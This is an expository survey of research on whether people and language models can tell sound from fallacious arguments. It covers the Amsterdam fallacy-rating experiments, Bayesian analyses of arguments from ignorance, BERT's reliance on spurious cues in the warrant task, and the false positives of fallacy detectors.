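Sound and unsound arguments can test people as well as programs. Many automatic scorers learn from crowd ratings, so it matters whether ordinary raters notice when an argument is unsound. The largest body of evidence comes from a project at the University of Amsterdam that ran from the mid-1990s to 2008. Its leaders, van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2011), describe about 50 experiments on 24 types of fallacy in *The extended pragma-dialectical argumentation theory empirically interpreted*. The participants, who had no training in argument, read short dialogues and rated how reasonable the last remark was.

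### The Amsterdam experiments

The aim was to test a theory called pragma-dialectics, which treats argument as a discussion that should settle a disagreement on its merits. The theory sets rules for such a discussion, and any move that breaks a rule is a fallacy. Fallacies therefore include more than unsound reasoning. For example, threatening an opponent breaks the rules because it stops the opponent from speaking, even though a threat offers no evidence to judge as weak or strong.

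In one dialogue, somebody says that a Ford "simply drives better" and gets the reply, "How would you know? You don't know the first thing about cars." The reply attacks the speaker without addressing the claim about Fords. In one of the reasonable counterparts, a researcher claims to have always done honest work, and the other speaker answers, "You have already been caught twice tampering with your research results." This is also a personal attack, and arguably a harsher one, but it is relevant because the researcher's honesty is in dispute.

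Most participants were Dutch secondary school pupils aged about 17. They usually rated between 36 and 48 dialogues, with several examples of each fallacy, so one odd dialogue could not decide the result. The topics were mostly ones that few people feel strongly about, and the setting was a home, a political debate or a scientific discussion. The scale ran from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable), with 4 as the neutral point. These are some of the average ratings:

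| Fallacy | What the speaker does | Fallacious remarks | Reasonable remarks | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical threat | Threatens violence if the other person persists | 2.04 | 5.64 | 0.57 |
| Abusive ad hominem | Insults the other person instead of answering | 2.91 | 5.29 | 0.47 |
| Tu quoque ("you too") | Replies that the critic has the same fault | 4.45 | 5.29 | 0.14 |
| Ad populum | Appeals to what everybody thinks | 2.77 | 5.88 | 0.40 |
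| Ad consequentiam (logical variant) | Accepts a claim because the alternative would be unwelcome | 3.92 | 4.39 | 0.00 |

The effect size is the proportion of the variation in ratings that is associated with whether a remark was fallacious or reasonable. The difference in ratings was statistically significant in every row except the last.

The pupils judged tu quoque leniently, rating it slightly above neutral. Van Eemeren and colleagues suggest that people expect serious speakers to act in line with what they say, so pointing out an inconsistency can look fair. Ratings varied with the setting, and in the first study tu quoque averaged 3.66 in scientific discussions, on the unreasonable side of the scale.

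The pattern also appeared outside the Netherlands, where five of the eight replications of the ad hominem study took place (two in Spain and one each in the UK, Germany and Indonesia). In every country, participants rated abusive attacks lowest (2.99 to 3.51), suggestions that the other person has a selfish motive higher, tu quoque higher still (3.93 to 4.54) and the reasonable remarks highest (4.88 to 5.24).

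The IBM annotators had to guess which of two arguments most people would prefer, and another experiment compared guesses of this kind with raters' own views. Fifty-six pupils rated some dialogues for themselves and others as they thought their friends or relatives would. Abusive attacks scored 2.90 when the pupils gave their own view and 3.28 when they guessed other people's, but neither this difference nor any other between the two conditions was significant. Asking raters to guess other people's opinions may therefore do little harm in itself, although a study of 56 people could easily miss a modest effect.

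### How closely the dialogues match

The fallacious and reasonable dialogues followed the same pattern of turns, but most were not minimal edits of each other. *Ordinary Language Users' Assessments of Misuse of Argument Schemes* (van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels, 2005) gives examples from four of the studies. In the ad populum study, one speaker says that Amsterdam has more crime than any other Dutch city because "everybody says so". In the reasonable counterpart, a speaker says that France is a popular holiday destination for the Dutch because a poll found that most of them go there. The counterpart has better evidence, but its topic is also different, and Dutch pupils may have found its claim easier to believe. A minimal edit would have kept Amsterdam and replaced "everybody says so" with police figures.

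The ad populum row in the table also overstates how well the raters told fallacious arguments from reasonable ones. The 5.88 is the average for unrelated reasonable dialogues that the experimenters mixed in to disguise the purpose of the study. The counterparts that cited polls and surveys averaged 5.02, which reduces the gap from 3.11 points to 2.25. The same problem affects slippery slope arguments, which warn that one step will lead to disaster. They averaged 3.31, and the later summary compares them with unrelated dialogues, which averaged 5.31, instead of their own counterparts, which averaged 4.97. Both gaps are still large when measured against the counterparts.

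The logical variant of ad consequentiam is more troubling, because in form it comes close to being a matched pair. It imitates a sound kind of argument called reductio ad absurdum, which supports a claim by showing that its denial would imply something false. Here are the two forms, applied to the bike lanes:

> The lanes must have cut injuries. If they hadn't, injuries would have fallen just as much on the matched streets, and that didn't happen.

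> The lanes must have cut injuries. If they hadn't, the city would have wasted its money, and nobody wants that.

The first argument points to a consequence that is false, and the second to one that is unpleasant. What the city wants has no bearing on whether the lanes worked. Yet the pupils' ratings of the two kinds of argument did not differ significantly. They rated the fallacy only just below neutral and the sound form only just above it. Van Eemeren and colleagues conclude that ordinary arguers often fail to recognise that reductio is sound and that its imitation is a fallacy. So the raters did worst on a fallacy that shares its structure with a sound argument, which is the situation matched pairs are designed to create.

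### Rudeness, agreement and easy examples

Personal attacks are rude as well as irrelevant, so the pupils may have given them low ratings for rudeness. *The Conventional Validity Of The Pragma-Dialectical Freedom Rule* (2002), an overview of six of the studies, gives two reasons to doubt this. First, the reasonable dialogues also contained rude phrases, such as "Are you out of your mind?" Second, the pupils rated fallacies lower in scientific discussions than in political ones, although rudeness should be equally out of place in both, since both are formal. The second reason is less convincing, because the pupils were told that in a scientific discussion it matters more who is right than whom one agrees with, which could have prompted stricter ratings. The project also statistically adjusted the ad hominem ratings for how polite each remark was, and the difference between fallacious and reasonable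 attacks remained.

Politeness is only one of the things "reasonable" can mean. *The Conventional Validity of Pragma-Dialectical Theory* (De Angelis, 2012) discusses a dialogue in which a child asks for more pocket money and the parent threatens to "box your ears". A pupil might call the threat unreasonable because it stops the child from making a case, which is the theory's reason, or because hitting children is wrong. The ratings don't show which reason a pupil had. When the researchers asked 24 pupils to justify some of their ratings in writing, they could interpret only 170 of the 288 answers.

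Van Eemeren and colleagues accept that most respondents could not say what was wrong with a fallacy, but reply that their theory defines reasonableness clearly, that the ratings matched its predictions, and that people can follow a rule without being able to state it. De Angelis is right that this doesn't show which rule people follow. But for testing scorers, it hardly matters whether a pupil who rejected "everybody says so" had a pragma-dialectical rule in mind, as long as the pupil was reacting to the poor support. It matters more for threats and insults, which people can reject on moral grounds without assessing any reasoning. The results for ad populum, slippery slopes, false analogies and arguments from ignorance are therefore better evidence about soundness than the more dramatic results for threats. All four averaged between 2.5 and 3.5.

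The ratings also depended on whether pupils agreed with what a speaker was defending. In two of the dialogues, one speaker refuses to discuss a subject, which the theory always counts as a fallacy. Pupils found the refusal unreasonable when the subject was euthanasia but not when it was a claim that white people are more intelligent than black people. Van Eemeren and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the pupils' sense of what was fallacious and their agreement with the speaker. De Angelis thinks the pupils may have had good reasons for refusing to debate the racist claim. Either way, the same move got different ratings because of its content. A matched pair guards against this by keeping the conclusion the same in both versions.

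Zenker (2010), in *Why Study The Overlap Between "Ought" And "Is" Anyways?*, objects that the dialogues were nearly trivial and expects the results not to hold for more realistic ones. He also points out that averages don't show how much individual pupils differed. For the same reason, we can't calculate the pupils' pairwise accuracy from them.

Van Eemeren and colleagues made each case as clear as they could because they wanted to know what people think of fallacies, not how good they are at spotting them. Later experiments used fallacies that were harder to see. Van Eemeren and Garssen (2023) explain in *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited* that an insult can pass for fair criticism of somebody who poses as an expert, and a threat can pass for friendly advice. People judged these disguised versions less unreasonable than the open ones. They also judged ad consequentiam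 less unreasonable in a form whose conclusion could be read as either a statement of fact or a recommendation.

The flaws in matched pairs are more like the disguised fallacies than the open ones, because the text around them still reads like a good argument. The Amsterdam raters also had an easier job than most crowd raters. They judged whether a single remark, already picked out for them, was reasonable, whereas the IBM annotators had to say whether they would recommend a whole argument to a friend. The Amsterdam results show that most people object to blatant fallacies when asked directly, but not how many would notice that the patients in a clinic's trial chose their own group, or would let that affect an overall score.

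### When a fallacy is good evidence

So far the labels have come from theorists, who sort arguments into fallacious and reasonable. De Angelis noticed that this fits poorly with a seven-point scale, since under the theory a speaker either breaks a rule or doesn't. Some psychologists think the scale is closer to the truth than the theory. Their main example is the argument from ignorance, which draws a conclusion from a lack of evidence to the contrary. The textbook case is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't, and the Amsterdam pupils rated such arguments at 2.56. But the argument that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects has the same form, and it is a good one if enough people have looked carefully.

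Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, proposed that the argument's form is legitimate and that the textbook examples are weak because of their content. Their account uses Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in light of evidence. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, applied this account to tests of whether a drug is toxic.

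Write *T* for the claim that the drug is toxic and *e* for a test that finds a toxic effect. The symbol ¬ means "not", so ¬*e* is a test that finds nothing. Three numbers matter:

- *h* is the prior, or how probable it was before the test that the drug is toxic.
- *n* is the sensitivity, the probability that the test finds an effect if the drug is toxic.
- *l* is the specificity, the probability that the test finds nothing if the drug is harmless.

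The positive argument says that the drug is toxic because the test found an effect. The probability that its conclusion is true is

P(*T* | *e*) = *nh* / [*nh* + (1 − *l*)(1 − *h*)].

The negative argument is the argument from ignorance, and says that the drug is harmless because the test found nothing. For this conclusion the probability is

P(¬*T* | ¬*e*) = *l*(1 − *h*) / [*l*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *n*)*h*].

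Suppose the prior is 0.5, the sensitivity 0.7 and the specificity 0.95. Out of 200 such drugs, 100 are toxic, and the test detects 70 of them. It also raises a false alarm for 5 of the 100 harmless ones. Of the 75 drugs that test positive, 70 are toxic, so the positive argument makes its conclusion about 93% probable. Of the 125 that test negative, 95 are harmless, so the negative argument makes its conclusion 76% probable. This argument from ignorance is weaker than the positive argument, but it still raises the probability of its conclusion well above the prior of 50%.

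We can also work out when the positive argument will give the higher probability. Comparing the two fractions and cancelling the common terms leaves the condition

*h*² *n*(1 − *n*) > (1 − *h*)² *l*(1 − *l*).

When the prior is 0.5, the condition holds if the specificity is higher than the sensitivity and the two add up to more than 1. Oaksford and Hahn say that many clinical and psychological tests meet these requirements, which would explain why people generally trust positive evidence more. But if only 10% of drugs of this kind are toxic, the order reverses, because a positive result makes toxicity 61% probable, while a negative result makes harmlessness 97% probable.

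The negative test still seems to be the weaker evidence, because it raised the chance that the drug was harmless only from 90% to 97%, while the positive result raised the chance of toxicity from 10% to 61%. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence separately from prior belief. It is the probability of the evidence if the conclusion is true, divided by its probability if the conclusion is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

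| Argument | Probability of the conclusion with a 50% prior | Probability with a 10% prior | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, because the test found an effect | 93% | 61% | *n* / (1 − *l*) = 14 |
| Harmless, because the test found nothing | 76% | 97% | *l* / (1 − *n*) ≈ 3.2 |

(The priors in the table are for toxicity.) An essay that cites a horoscope as evidence for a well-known fact has a very probable conclusion, but the horoscope adds no support. A scorer that responds only to the conclusion's probability will reward people for defending claims it already rates as probable. The likelihood ratio is a better guide than that probability to how much the premises support the conclusion.

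Evidence can also accumulate. If three independent tests find no harm, each multiplies the odds that the drug is harmless by 3.2, and together they raise the probability from 50% to 97%. More failures to disprove ghosts wouldn't help in the same way, because such a failure is about as likely if there are no ghosts as if there are. The ratio is therefore close to 1, and belief in ghosts stays where it started, which for most people is very low.

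Some theorists say that the ghost argument fails because it shifts the burden of proof onto the sceptic. Hahn and colleagues reply that this labels the weakness without explaining it. Anyone who offers a good reason has met the burden of proof, so we still need to know why a lack of contrary evidence is a good reason in some cases and a bad one in others.

Other supposed fallacies vary in strength too. Hahn and Oaksford (2006) argue in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* that the force of a slippery slope argument depends on how likely the feared outcome is and how bad it would be. They compare the warning that legalising cannabis will increase heroin use with one that it will increase listening to reggae. Even if the two outcomes were equally likely, only the first would be much of a reason against legalisation. In *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007), they apply this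 approach to a wider range of classic fallacies and treat them as forms of argument whose strength depends on their content.

### How people rated the evidence

The 2004 study used dialogues on two topics. Participants found positive arguments more convincing than negative ones, were more convinced by 50 tests than by one, and gave higher ratings when a character in the dialogue already leaned towards the conclusion. These results fit the Bayesian account, though the difference between one test and 50 is hard to miss.

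Hahn and colleagues therefore tried a less obvious change with 73 students and staff at Cardiff University. In one dialogue, Brenda tries to make Adam more certain that privatising public transport is beneficial. In some versions the evidence comes from a non-governmental research body, and in others it comes from passers-by in a television street interview. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how convinced Adam should now be. This wording suits a study of soundness because participants judged how much the evidence should persuade Adam, not whether it would.

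| What changed | Stronger version | Weaker version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the source | 5.58 | 3.21 | 2.37 |
| Positive or negative argument | 4.53 | 4.27 | 0.26 |
| Adam's initial belief | 4.47 | 4.32 | 0.15 |

All three differences were statistically significant, but the source mattered far more than the other two. Changing the source is close to a matched-pair edit because it weakens the support while keeping the topic and conclusion the same. This result is more encouraging than the one for ad consequentiam. However, every participant rated all the versions, so they had a good chance to notice what was changing, and a street interview is an obviously poor source on the economics of transport.

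The ratings also show only that people's judgments changed in the direction the theory predicts. Nobody measured each participant's own probability estimates and checked whether the ratings changed by the amount those estimates imply. Hahn and colleagues acknowledge that their theory describes what a good evaluation would be but doesn't explain how people arrive at one.

A second experiment looked at arguments with the same structure as the one about ghosts, in which the lack of a denial supports a positive claim. The strength of such an argument depends on how complete the records are. For example, the organiser of a staff picnic, asked whether Smith is coming, might answer that Smith hasn't said no. This is almost no evidence if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but if everyone has replied, it means Smith is coming.

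Seventy-two students rated arguments about a library catalogue, a train timetable, hospital notes and a newspaper archive. Each student saw only one version of the argument on each topic, so they couldn't compare versions. The ghost-like arguments averaged 3.36 out of 10. Hahn and colleagues point out that this is significantly above zero, but that result is easy to get on a scale with no negative ratings.

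The differences between topics are better evidence that students weren't judging the form alone, since a form should then have ranked the same on every topic. For the library, students gave 6.16 to the ghost-like argument that a book is on the shelf because the catalogue doesn't say it is missing, but only 4.0 to the argument that it is not on the shelf because the catalogue doesn't say it is there. On two other topics, the ghost-like form scored lower than the other kind of negative argument.

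### Pairs that need graded labels

A test that labels every argument from ignorance as unsound would therefore penalise scorers that correctly rate some of them as sound. If a fallacy detector flags the argument about a well-tested drug, the result is a false positive, even though the detector has recognised the form correctly. The designer needs to check the evidence in each argument and, in some cases, label the versions by how strong that evidence is.

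The drug example shows how this could work. Each version below is an argument that a drug is harmless because a test found no toxic effect. The prior is always 50% and the test's specificity is always 95%, so only the test's sensitivity changes.

| What the argument says about the test | Probability that the drug is harmless | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| It detects 95% of toxic drugs | 95% | 19 |
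| It detects 50% of toxic drugs | 66% | 1.9 |
| It detects 10% of toxic drugs | 51% | 1.1 |

The last version gives almost no support, so most people would call it unsound. The middle one is harder to label, because it might be good enough for deciding which drug to study next but not which to sell. With only two labels, a designer would have to draw an arbitrary line between them, and the test would penalize a scorer for no good reason if its line fell elsewhere.

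Ranking the versions avoids this. People with different priors will disagree about how likely the drug is to be harmless, but a more sensitive test makes a negative result more convincing for all of them, unless they were already certain. The designer can check whether the scorer ranks the three versions correctly. Pairwise accuracy still works, with "stronger" and "weaker" in place of "sound" and "unsound". Ranking works best when the versions differ in only one feature of the evidence. If one version had a more sensitive test and the other a more reliable source, the order could depend on numbers missing from the text.

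Many pairs don't need graded labels. The bike lane argument with the broken comparison, for example, is unsound whatever one believed beforehand. Graded labels are for arguments from ignorance, slippery slopes, appeals to authority and other forms in which the same wording can introduce evidence that is anywhere from worthless to excellent.

### The same fallacy in emotional language

Matched pairs usually change the reasoning and keep the style. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) instead had language models make fallacious arguments more emotional without repairing the reasoning. If people judge only the reasoning, they should find the fallacy equally often in both versions.

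The originals were short, human-written examples from educational websites, covering five fallacies: hasty generalisation, personal attack, appeal to popularity, false cause and circular reasoning. The models rewrote them by telling a short personal story, evoking a mental image or swapping in emotionally loaded words. One rewritten argument reads, "Being sadly overweight leads to a heartbreakingly shortened lifespan because it's tragically unhealthy." Without the three adverbs, it is the same circular argument.

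Chen and colleagues made four emotional versions of each of 200 arguments, giving 1,000 texts including the originals. Three crowdworkers read each text. All were native English speakers from the US or UK with some higher education. They named the fallacy or chose "none", rated how convincing the argument was from 1 to 5, and said which emotion they felt most strongly.

| Measure | Original arguments | Emotional versions |
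|---|---|---|
| Share that readers marked as fallacious | About 91% | About 86% |
| Accuracy in naming the fallacy (F1, averaged over categories) | 0.563 | About 0.48 |

The second row is a relative fall of 14.5%. Readers did worse with every combination of model and technique, and worst (0.380) when Qwen3-32B used loaded words. Readers did better on versions with more added text, so extra length doesn't explain the fall. Chen and colleagues suggest that a story or mental picture leaves the original argument intact, while loaded words are scattered through it and make the fallacy harder to pick out.

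The emotional versions were rated only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing on average. Most ratings in the study were the lowest possible, so readers seem to have found these textbook fallacies weak however they were worded. The emotional language affected readers' ability to say what was wrong with an argument more than their willingness to believe it, so comparing the two versions on convincingness ratings alone would have missed most of the effect.

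Some of the fall may come from the rewriting. In a preliminary check of 200 rewritten arguments, only 89% kept the original fallacy. Chen and colleagues then dropped the technique that most often damaged the reasoning and chose models partly for how well they preserved it, so the share was probably higher in the main study. But each rewritten argument kept its original label in the answer key, so if a model had accidentally changed the fallacy, a reader who judged the new text correctly would have been marked wrong.

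The emotions that readers reported are harder to interpret. Readers who felt fear scored 0.283 at naming the fallacy and those who felt sadness scored 0.337, compared with 0.437 for those who felt no emotion and 0.528 for those who felt enjoyment. Fear may make people worse at spotting fallacies, but people who miss the fallacy in a frightening argument may also be more frightened by it. The models often failed to evoke the intended emotion, so the experiment could not control which emotion readers felt.

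The study also had no sound arguments, so it can't show whether the emotional language made readers worse at telling good reasoning from bad or only more reluctant to call anything a fallacy.

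## Language models choosing the missing premise of an argument

Most arguments depend on a premise that nobody writes down. Someone who says "It is raining, so you should take an umbrella" assumes that it is bad to get wet. In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin named this kind of premise the warrant, because it links the reason to the claim. To judge whether an argument is sound, a reader has to work out its warrant and decide whether to accept it. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test of whether computers can work out the warrant.

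### One reason and two warrants

Each item in the test has a claim, a reason and two possible warrants. One warrant makes the reason support the claim, and the other makes the same reason support the opposite claim. The model has to pick the warrant that fits. Here is one item, slightly reworded:

- **Claim:** Google is not a harmful monopoly.
- **Reason:** Anyone can choose to avoid Google.
- **Warrant 1:** Other search engines do not send their users to Google.
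- **Warrant 2:** All other search engines send their users to Google.

If other search engines work independently of Google, people who dislike Google can use one of them instead, which counts against the claim that Google is a harmful monopoly. If they all redirect to Google, people end up there whichever one they choose. Warrant 1 is therefore the right answer. Reaching this answer by reasoning requires knowing that Google is a search engine and understanding how redirection affects people's choices.

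The right warrant does not have to be true. In another item, somebody argues that marijuana isn't a gateway drug because milk isn't one, even though most people drink it as children. The right answer is "milk is similar to marijuana", a poor analogy but the one the argument assumes. A model could therefore get every item right and still be unable to tell sound arguments from unsound ones. The task tests only one part of soundness, whether the premises together support the conclusion.

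Habernal and colleagues took the arguments from readers' comments on a *New York Times* debate page and hired crowdworkers to write the warrants. One commenter wanted to ban declawing cats because cats need their claws for defence. A worker first made this reason support the opposite claim by writing that most house cats don't face enemies. Workers then changed the warrant as little as possible to make it support the original claim, which gave "most house cats face enemies". Other workers checked that only one warrant fitted, and an expert settled disputes. This produced 1,970 items.

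The right warrant was thus always an edited version of the wrong one, and editing can leave traces in the wording. Habernal and colleagues tried a simple program that picked whichever warrant looked less like natural English. It was right on 61.7% of the development items but only 50.0% of the test items.

A group of 173 people answered ten questions each and averaged 79.8%. Those with extensive training in reasoning, logic or argument averaged 90.9%. Familiarity with the topic made little difference. The best of the early neural networks got 56.0%. In a public competition on the same task, only one system scored above 60%.

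### What BERT learned from the warrants

A year later, Niven and Kao trained the large version of BERT 20 times on the 1,210 training items, using different random settings each time (*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, 2019). The best run got 77.0% of the test items right, less than three points below the average person in the earlier survey. The median run got 71.2%, and five of the 20 runs failed to learn the task.

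BERT's performance was suspiciously good for a model with so little knowledge of the subjects under debate. Niven and Kao therefore trained and tested it with part of each item missing. A model that relies on reasoning should do no better than chance when given the warrants without the claim and reason, because there is no argument to complete.

| What BERT saw | Median run | Best run |
|---|---|---|
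| Claim, reason and warrants | 71.2% | 77.0% |
| Warrants only | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| Reason and warrants | 57.4% | 75.0% |
| Claim and warrants | 50.3% | 73.2% |

Niven and Kao break the 77% into 71% from the warrants alone, four points from including the reason, and two from including the claim. This breakdown is too neat, since it combines the best of 20 runs from each set-up, and the median run got worse when BERT saw the reason or the claim as well as the warrants. The medians in the top two rows give a simpler comparison, in which BERT came within four points of its usual score without seeing any arguments.

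Something in the wording of the warrants must have given the answers away. To look for such cues, Niven and Kao counted words that appear in one warrant of an item but not in the other. Write *n* for the number of items and α for the number in which a given word does this. The word's **coverage** is

ξ = α / *n*,

the share of items in which the word could help a model choose. Its **productivity** is

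π = (items in which the warrant with the word is right) / α.

With two warrants to choose from, a word is useful if its productivity is above one half. The strongest single cue was "not", with a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61% over the whole dataset. The Google item is one of those in which it works. Suppose a program always picks the warrant containing "not" and tosses a coin when the word doesn't distinguish the two. Its expected accuracy is

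ξπ + (1 − ξ)/2 = 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.18 ≈ 57%.

BERT must have used cues other than "not" to reach 71% on the test items from the warrants. Among the test items alone, the productivity of "not" was only 52%, so the same program would get about 52% of them right. Niven and Kao found weaker cues in common words like "is", "do" and "are", and in phrases like "will not". They also found signs that BERT relied less on "not" than simpler models did. It had apparently learned when to ignore the word and use other cues.

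### Negating the claims

The design of the task offered a way to remove these cues. Since the wrong warrant makes the reason support the opposite claim, negating the claim turns the wrong warrant into the right one. Niven and Kao added a negated copy of every item to the development and test sets:

| | Original item | Negated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly | Google is a harmful monopoly |
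| Reason | Anyone can choose to avoid Google | Anyone can choose to avoid Google |
| Right warrant | Other search engines do not send their users to Google | All other search engines send their users to Google |
| Wrong warrant | All other search engines send their users to Google | Other search engines do not send their users to Google |

The result is a kind of contrast set in which the edit changes the claim. A program that picks the warrant with "not" gets the original right and the copy wrong. Now take 100 items in which "not" appears in only one warrant. The program gets about 61 of the originals right, and it gets the copies of the other 39 right, which makes 100 out of 200. For any word, the productivity over originals and copies together is

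[πα + (1 − π)α] / 2α = 1/2.

Coverage stays the same, because the number of items and the number containing the cue word both double, but the word no longer helps predict the answer.

The same reasoning applies to phrases, length, punctuation and any other feature of the warrants. A model given only the warrants gets the same input for an original and its copy, so it makes the same choice both times and is right exactly once. Adding the reason to the input doesn't change this, because the reason is also the same in both.

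When Niven and Kao tested BERT on the altered set, it averaged 50.4% and its best run scored 53.3%. Given only the warrants, it never scored above 50.2%. They later fixed a bug in how they set the random seeds and got similar results, with an average of 50.9% and a best run of 53.9%.

They concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. That is a reasonable description of the models they trained, but it is less informative about what BERT could have learned. They trained it on the original items, where the cues helped predict the answer, and tested it on items where they no longer did. A model that had learned a little about arguments but usually relied on the cues could also have scored close to 50%.

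An accuracy of 50% also doesn't show whether BERT was guessing or ignoring the claim. Its consistency, the share of pairs in which it got both versions right, would have distinguished the two.

### The cues that remained

Training BERT on negated copies too makes the old cues useless from the start. Niven and Kao report in a footnote that this raised BERT's score above chance, but they attribute the gain to new cues that involve the claim and the warrants together.

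They don't list these cues, but the Google item shows how one could work. The claim and the right warrant both contain "not" in the original, and neither does in the copy. A program could get both versions right by picking the warrant with "not" if the claim has "not", and the warrant without it otherwise. It wouldn't need to read the reason or know what a search engine is.

Negating the claims can't remove a cue like this, because the claim and the right answer change together. Wherever negation adds or removes a "not", the rule is right on both versions or wrong on both, so if it works for 61% of such originals, it also works for 61% of their negated copies. Niven and Kao therefore kept the negated copies out of the training data, so that combinations of claim and warrant that worked in training would not work in the same way in the test. Their original paper described the training data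 wrongly, and they later issued a correction.

Habernal and colleagues had already tried adding opposite claims to the training data in 2018, but they kept the original test. Their networks then did no better than chance. Habernal and colleagues thought the opposing claims were too similar in wording for the networks to tell apart. Niven and Kao's results suggest that the networks also failed because the added items removed the warrant cues they would otherwise have learned.

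Balancing a cue across right and wrong answers removes that cue but leaves others in place. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) illustrates this with four tiny reviews. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the answer. But a model can still memorise the word pairs, and one that has learned that "very good" is positive will misread "not very good".

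One could also balance pairs of words, then groups of three, and so on. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that continuing up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn. A designer therefore has to decide which combinations should determine the answer. In the warrant task, the answer should depend on the claim, reason and warrant together. Removing the cues shared by claims and warrants would require another version of each item, with the same claim but a new reason that makes the other warrant right. Such reasons would be much harder to write than negated claims.

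### Later models

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested newer models on the altered items without training them on the task. For each item, they wrote two texts, each combining the reason and the claim with one of the two warrants, and counted the text to which the model assigned a higher probability as its choice.

| Model | Original items | Altered items |
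|---|---|---|
| BERT (large) | 47.7% | 51.7% |
| XLNet (large) | 56.3% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa (large) | 54.3% | 59.9% |

None of these models did worse on the altered items, which makes sense because they had not been trained on labelled examples in which "not" tended to mark the right answer. RoBERTa's 59.9% is modest but clearly better than the trained BERT's result. Zhou and colleagues list human accuracy as 90.9% for both versions, the score that people with extensive training got on the original questions.

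Ajjour and colleagues included the original test in their 2026 benchmark of much stronger models. Llama-3.3-70B got an F1 score of 0.908 with four worked examples and 0.865 without any, and Qwen3-32B got 0.876 with examples. These scores are close to the accuracy of the trained people, and four examples are far too few to teach a model how often "not" marks the right warrant. Llama's score fell to 0.549 when prompted to think step by step, but that figure is unreliable because the models had little room to write out their reasoning, and Ajjour and colleagues substituted a random answer whenever they couldn't find one in the output.

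The high scores still don't show whether the models follow the arguments. The items have been public since 2018, so the models may have been trained on them. A model might also choose whichever warrant is true. In the Google item, other search engines don't all redirect to Google, so choosing the true warrant gives the right answer to the original and the wrong answer to the negated copy. The altered test would reveal this, but there appears to be no published result on it for any model from 2025 or 2026, and today's best models may well pass.

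Researchers can also run the partial-input test on models they prompt rather than train. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) does this for multiple-choice questions by showing a model only the answer options and comparing its accuracy with that of always giving the most common answer. A good score doesn't always mean the model used a superficial cue. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning of 12 models and found that some recalled relevant facts or eliminated options, while others looked for the odd one out. One model picked the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen, but failed when the researchers made a kitchen item the right answer.

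*Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, in which models chose the part removed from a real argument from five options. The questions about linked premises, which support a conclusion only in combination, are the most similar to the warrant task. On these, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got average F1 scores between 53% and 69%, depending on the source of the arguments. Guessing would give about 20%.

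The wrong options in this test are other, randomly chosen statements from the same text, so a model can sometimes rule them out by topic. On questions about chains of reasoning, GPT-4o scored 90% for scientific papers but only 49% to 65% for the other six sources. Gemechu and colleagues found that the papers averaged 324 argument parts, compared with 5 to 26 for the other sources. A random statement from a long paper is more likely to be on a different topic, which makes the right answer easier to spot.

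## Fallacy detectors tested on matched valid and fallacious arguments

In the warrant task, a model only has to find the premise that completes an argument, whereas a fallacy detector reads a complete argument and decides whether its reasoning is flawed. Researchers who build detectors call an argument without a fallacy "valid", usually meaning that the premises reasonably support the conclusion, not that they guarantee it.

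Detectors generally learn from labelled examples, and many flag too many valid arguments, partly because of how researchers collect the valid examples.

### Learning fallacies from news comments

For *CoCoLoFa*, Yeh, Wan and Huang (2024) paid 143 crowdworkers to write comments on 648 news articles. They told each worker either to commit a particular fallacy or to comment without one, and GPT-4 suggested improvements to the drafts. The eight fallacies were appeals to authority, the majority, nature, tradition and worse problems, plus false dilemmas, hasty generalisations and slippery slopes. The workers wrote 7,706 comments, of which 3,130 were meant to be free of fallacies.

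A BERT model trained on most of the comments got an F1 score of 0.86 on the rest. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the hit rate. It doesn't count the valid arguments a model correctly leaves unflagged, so a model can have a good F1 and still produce many false positives. BERT's precision was 83% and its recall 89% on a test set of 481 fallacious comments and 317 valid ones, which implies that it flagged about 28% of the valid comments.

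The detector did much worse on 500 real comments from *New York Times* readers, labelled by an expert. Only 45% of its flags were right, or 18% when counting only the eight fallacies it was trained on. For GPT-4o, which had no special training, the figures were 52% and 21%. Some of these errors may be disagreements about the labels. When two linguists labelled 237 of the CoCoLoFa comments, their agreement on whether a comment was free of fallacies was low, with a kappa of 0.28.

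A deeper problem is that workers who wrote valid comments had no reason to make them resemble fallacies, as many good arguments do. In *Detecting Argumentative Fallacies in the Wild*, Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2023) explain this resemblance using argumentation schemes, which are common patterns of argument, each with a list of critical questions. An appeal to expert opinion is a fallacy only if it fails one of its questions. They wrote a valid and a fallacious argument for each of seven schemes. The valid appeal to expert opinion cites a professor of virology on whether sneezing spreads viruses, while the fallacious one cites Stephen Hawking as an expert on AI.

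If most appeals to experts in the training data are fallacious, a detector can do well by recognising the scheme and ignoring the critical questions. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) tested for this with valid arguments that follow the same schemes as the fallacies but answer the critical questions. A detector based on ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, flagged 16.6% of the ordinary valid examples as fallacious and 58.9% of the matched ones.

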